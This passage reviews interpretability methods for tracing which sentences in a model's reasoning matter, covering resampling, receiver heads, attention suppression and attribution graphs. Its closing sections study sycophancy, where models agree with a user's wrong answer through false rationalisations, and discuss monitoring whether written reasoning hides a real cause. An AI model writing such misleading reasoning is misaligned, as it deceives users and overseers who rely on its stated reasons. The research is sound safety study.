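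Resampling can also measure how much one sentence changes the probability that a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears. In one trace, the model counted digits in a book's page numbers, calculated a difference of 89, and wrote that this seemed large. Five later sentences rechecked the work, and that remark raised the probability of each by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier sentence that added up the digits lowered the probability of one late check by 0.22. These are total effects, because the model rewrites everything after the replaced sentence.

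### Receiver heads

The attention method looks for heads in which many later sentences attend to the same few earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention map into a map of sentences. For each sentence $k$, they then averaged the attention it received from later sentences at least four places away, which gives a score $b_k$. To find heads whose scores have a few sharp peaks, they calculated the kurtosis of the $K$ scores in a trace:

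$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^2\Big)^2}$$

If one sentence out of 20 has a score of 0.20 and the others have 0.01, the kurtosis is about 18. If ten have 0.02 and the other ten have 0.01, it is 1. The heads with the highest kurtosis are called receiver heads.

Kurtosis depends on how few sentences stand out, not on how much attention they get. Even one score of 0.011 among nineteen of 0.010 gives a kurtosis of about 18. A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink could therefore count as a receiver head because of how it divides the small remainder.

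The receiver heads were fairly consistent across problems, with kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlating at 0.67 with scores from the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the average correlation was 0.45 even for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement comes from something that affects heads in general, such as position or punctuation.

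These heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations. This matches the resampling results for plans and doubt but not for self-checks, which had fairly low importance there.

As with single tokens, a sentence's position affects its score in two opposing ways. A later sentence competes for attention with a larger number of preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. These effects do not necessarily cancel. Excluding pairs less than four sentences apart removes only part of the preference for nearby text. The researchers looked for signs that position had invalidated their findings and found none, but they did not correct for position. Since different kinds of sentences tend to occur at different points in a trace, the comparison between kinds remains uncertain.

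The researchers also ran the traces through the base Qwen-14B, which had no training in long reasoning. Receiver heads in the reasoning model gave the highest-scoring sentences 1.8 times as much attention as those in the base model did. This suggests that training taught the model to focus on key sentences. However, the difference did not recur in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the researchers call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The traces also came from the reasoning model, so they were less typical of what the base model would write.

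### Removing receiver heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them and had the model solve 32 maths problems 16 times each. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads from the same layers. The model has 1,920 heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
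| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. With 256 removed, the gap between the groups was about 4 points, well within the uncertainty. With 512 removed, it was almost 10 points and significant (p = 0.02). Excluding runs that never reached an answer left the gap about the same.

The result supports the claim that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but removing the control heads caused a drop about three quarters as large. The gap became clear only when the "receiver" group contained more than a quarter of the model's heads, which is too many for a specialised mechanism. In some late layers, more than half the heads were receiver heads, so the researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls there, and the two groups overlapped. The overlap would tend to shrink the gap, but the controls in those layers were no longer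 a random sample.

The researchers suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors, which could explain why accuracy fell only after so many heads were removed. This differs from self-repair within one forward pass because the model can correct a mistake in its own text hundreds of tokens later.

Removing a whole head also can't show that the head matters because of its attention to thought anchors. A narrower test would block only the receiver heads' attention from later sentences to the anchors, and compare the damage with that from blocking equally strong attention to other sentences.

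An informal follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, ablated receiver heads in the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-14B models and repeated the resampling. It reports that plans doubled in importance while calculations became less important. But the importance of plans also rose when random heads were ablated, and the experiment used one problem and 12 rollouts, too few to estimate such differences reliably.

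### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The third method is an attention knockout across all layers and heads. Bogdan and colleagues kept the text of a trace unchanged, stopped every later token from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each of those tokens. They averaged the logarithm of this change over the tokens in each later sentence, which gave one number for every pair of sentences.

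Because the measure averages logarithms, small changes spread over a sentence can score higher than a large change in one token. Suppose one token in a two-token sentence changes by 1 and the other by 0.0001. The sentence gets the same score as if both tokens had changed by 0.01. A sentence in which both tokens change by 0.02 would score higher, although its largest change is 50 times smaller. A link that affects only one decisive number could therefore look weak.

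The researchers describe the result as a direct effect. But in a single pass, blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence closes every route out of it, including indirect routes through the internal states of positions in between. Only the wording of the later sentences stays fixed, so the effect is direct in the sense that it doesn't depend on the sentence changing what the model writes next. If a later sentence restates the suppressed one, the model can still get the content from the restatement, and the original can seem unimportant.

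Suppression also gives the model an unfamiliar input. In one trace, the model's output mentions an earlier expectation of 20 bits. When the earlier calculation is hidden, that remark refers to text the model can no longer attend to. The model's predictions may change because the text no longer makes sense, even if the calculation had no specific role in what follows. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they compared suppression with resampling, in which the model always processes ordinary text.

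### How well the three measures agree

The table gives the average rank correlations over the 20 traces.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention from receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

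The agreement is consistent but weak. Attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression did in 19. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that, of two random sentences from a trace, the one with more attention from receiver heads also had more influence about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A correlation of 0.34 would raise this to about 61 percent.

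Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Noise lowers a correlation, so the true agreement is probably higher, but distance could raise the correlation. If suppression and resampling both give larger values for neighbouring sentences, they will correlate even if they rank those neighbours differently. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would remove this effect.

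### Is it 19 bits or 20?

The question in the paper's main example is how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. One base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first multiplied five by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

While the model was working toward 20 as its answer, the share of rollouts that reached the right answer fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Of the five alternatives the paper lists from other rollouts at this point, only the two that began converting the number as a whole led to the right answer. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would have missed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the useful calculation.

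The model then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which needs 19 bits because it lies between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>. It flagged the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, rechecked the conversion, and proposed that leading zeros don't count. Receiver heads attended most to the sentences that started a calculation or stated a key result. Suppression linked the decision to double-check the answer of 20 (sentence 12) with the conflicting result (sentence 43) and the explanation (sentence 66). It also linked the decimal value (sentence 32) with the decision to recheck it (sentence 46) and the confirmation (sentence 59).

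These links make sense, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so hiding sentence 12 might affect sentence 66 mainly because the model can no longer copy the phrase. The links from 32 to 46 and 59 are more convincing because those sentences share no obvious wording. The researchers also picked these peaks from one trace and do not report how often equally strong peaks link unrelated sentences.

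None of the five highlighted links starts at sentence 13, although it was the most important sentence in the trace as measured by resampling. These results are compatible because once the conversion is written out, the model can attend to it when writing later sentences and no longer needs the proposal that led to it. Attention suppression can therefore miss the sentence that decided the outcome, especially if its role was to determine what the model would write next.

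### The same methods on legal cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, applied these methods to invented criminal cases in a five-day course project. A language model wrote 92 cases, and the reasoning model had to judge each defendant guilty or innocent. Most of the analysis covers 18 ambiguous cases, in which the reasoning model reached each verdict at least three times in ten attempts.

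The main resampling experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, far above the mid-sized range. The sentences that most influenced the verdict mostly recalled facts rather than expressing plans or doubts. This is plausible for a task that depends on weighing evidence, and it suggests that the importance of planning sentences in the maths traces is specific to that kind of problem.

Average attention to a sentence poorly predicted its influence on the verdict, with a correlation of 0.23. Heads attended mostly to recent sentences, and most of the influential sentences received less attention than average. The example maps come from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which JeaniceK and colleagues ran on only five cases with ten rollouts each. They describe the correlation as weak, while Bogdan and colleagues treat one of 0.22 as support for their account. The two figures aren't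 directly comparable, because the first concerns influence on the final verdict and the second on later sentences. But both correlations are too low for attention alone to identify the important sentences.

For suppression, JeaniceK and colleagues used R1-Distill-Llama-8B and deleted each sentence from the text instead of masking it. Deletion shifts the position of every later token but otherwise has much the same effect as masking. Sentences depended most on the sentence just before them. There were also some longer links, such as one from sentence 3 to sentence 19 in a drugs case. Both sentences begin with "The prosecution says" and mention the legal threshold, so the researchers suspect that induction heads, which copy repeated phrases, produced the link.

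Changing the threshold in sentence 3 from 28 grams to 60 could separate the two explanations, because it changes the sentence's meaning but keeps almost all of its wording. The defendant's 47 grams would then be under the threshold. If sentence 19 uses the threshold from sentence 3, the model should become less likely to write that the amount is over it. If the link consists only of copied phrases, that probability should barely change.

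Deleting sentences from the indictment mostly affected the places where the model restated them. The researchers suggest that finding out how the model used those facts would require deleting the restatements too, which they did not have time to try.

They also found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31, and present this as consistent with the maths results. But Bogdan and colleagues found no tendency for receiver heads in the same model to be in later layers on maths problems. Which heads qualify probably depends on the text or on details of the calculation. Across the legal cases, the measures of importance seemed to pick out different sentences, though the group did not calculate correlations and used different models for different measures.

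### From the answer back to the reasoning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, asked whether the final answer depends on the reasoning. In three distilled R1 models, answers across a range of subjects improved when the reasoning was included. Answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning, and some heads in middle layers closely tracked it, including passages of self-reflection. The researchers then applied activation patching to the reasoning tokens and found that altering key ones could reliably change the answer.

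This is better evidence than the attention maps alone that information flows from the reasoning to the answer. But the conclusion often appears in the reasoning before the answer begins. If the reasoning ends with "the number has 19 bits", the model can copy 19 from there into the answer, and patching that token should change the answer whether or not the preceding calculation produced the 19. Tracing the answer further back requires following links within the reasoning.

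Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method for this called CAGE. It starts with any existing method that scores how much each earlier sentence influenced a newly generated one. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and collects them in a matrix $A$ with one row per sentence. The total influence, over routes of any length, is then

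$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning followed by an answer. Of the direct influence on the answer, 0.1 comes from the first prompt sentence, 0.2 from the second and 0.7 from the reasoning. Of the influence on the reasoning, 0.9 comes from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. If we count only direct influence on the answer, the second prompt sentence seems twice as important as the first. If we also count influence that passes through the reasoning, the first prompt sentence's total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the second's is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

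The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it multiplies influence across sentences instead of layers. Walker and Ewetz tested it with five scoring methods, only one of which uses attention. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths questions. They then measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the influence. The table compares direct influence with CAGE.

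| Scoring method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention multiplied by gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Blanking a sentence, change in all predictions | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| Replacing a sentence with plausible text | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Blanking a sentence, drop in the output's probability | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

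CAGE helped most with the methods that change the input and made almost no difference to the attention scores. In a second test, the researchers blanked out prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved this result for every scoring method, but again less for attention than for most others.

Coverage compares the scores with what a person would need to solve the problem, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The blanking test measures an effect on the model, but only for sentences in the prompt. CAGE could do well on both tests if it gave a prompt sentence the right total score but traced its influence through the wrong reasoning steps. Setting negative scores to zero also hides cases where one sentence makes another less likely, such as the sum in the page-number trace that made a later check less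 likely. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

### Did the answer use the stated reasoning?

A sentence in a model's reasoning can change its answer without stating the real reason for the change. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that agreed with a user's wrong answer to a science question they usually answered correctly without the suggestion. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested tidal waves as an answer. The model favoured the right answer until its fifth sentence, which cited the village as a reason to agree.

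The researchers used resampling to find sentences that lowered the share of correct rollouts by at least 50 percentage points. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87 percent of the traces that agreed with the user contained such a sentence, and 41 percent of these sentences, the largest group, were what the researchers call false rationalisations. Replacing one of these could change the answer, so the answer depended on it, but the user's suggestion presumably led the model to write it. Resampling and suppression would both correctly identify the sentence as influential, but a reader who accepted it as the reason for the answer would still be misled.

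These sentences may not mark a single point where the model commits to an answer, either. The researchers counted 1,462 of them in 101 traces, or more than 14 per trace. The share of correct rollouts can fall that far so often only if it recovers in between, which suggests that the model was undecided for much of the trace.

An experimenter can look for a cause that the model's reasoning leaves out by blocking attention to the suspected part of the prompt, but the result depends on when the block starts. Suppose a user's hint raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.8 by leading the model to write biased reasoning. If the experimenter keeps that reasoning and blocks only the attention from the answer to the hint, the probability might fall to 0.79, since the reasoning is already biased. Blocking attention to the hint from the start, and letting the model write new reasoning,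 would bring the probability back to about 0.2. The experimenter could then compare the new reasoning with the old. If the old reasoning never mentioned the hint, it left out a real cause of the answer.

This kind of test is the main thing attention tracing could add to monitoring written reasoning. A person or program monitoring only the text can't tell whether a sentence depended on something the text never mentions. An intervention can show that it did, if the monitor suspects the right part of the prompt and uses a matched control. A null result is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the same content may also reach the reasoning from another part of the prompt. Even a clear link does not show how the model used the information or whether the written reasoning describes that use correctly.

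These methods need access to the model's internals, so only the developer, or someone with similar access, could use them to monitor a model with unpublished weights. Compute is another limit. Resampling all 144 sentences of an average trace with 100 rollouts each would take 14,400 continuations. Suppression takes about one extra pass per sentence, and receiver scores need only one recorded pass. Researchers could use receiver scores to choose sentences for the more compute-intensive tests, but with correlations of about 0.2, the scores would miss many important sentences.

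Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, may be more practical for continuous monitoring. Duszenko and colleagues used them to distinguish sentences that committed a model to agreeing with the user from those that committed it to the right answer, with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85 percent, where guessing would give 50. In the legal cases, the best probe was right up to 95 percent of the time when predicting which verdict R1-Distill-Llama-8B would give if stopped at a particular sentence, but probes trained on these cases gave mixed to poor results on other kinds of judgment. A probe can detect that the model is leaning towards an answer, but finding the cause still requires an intervention.
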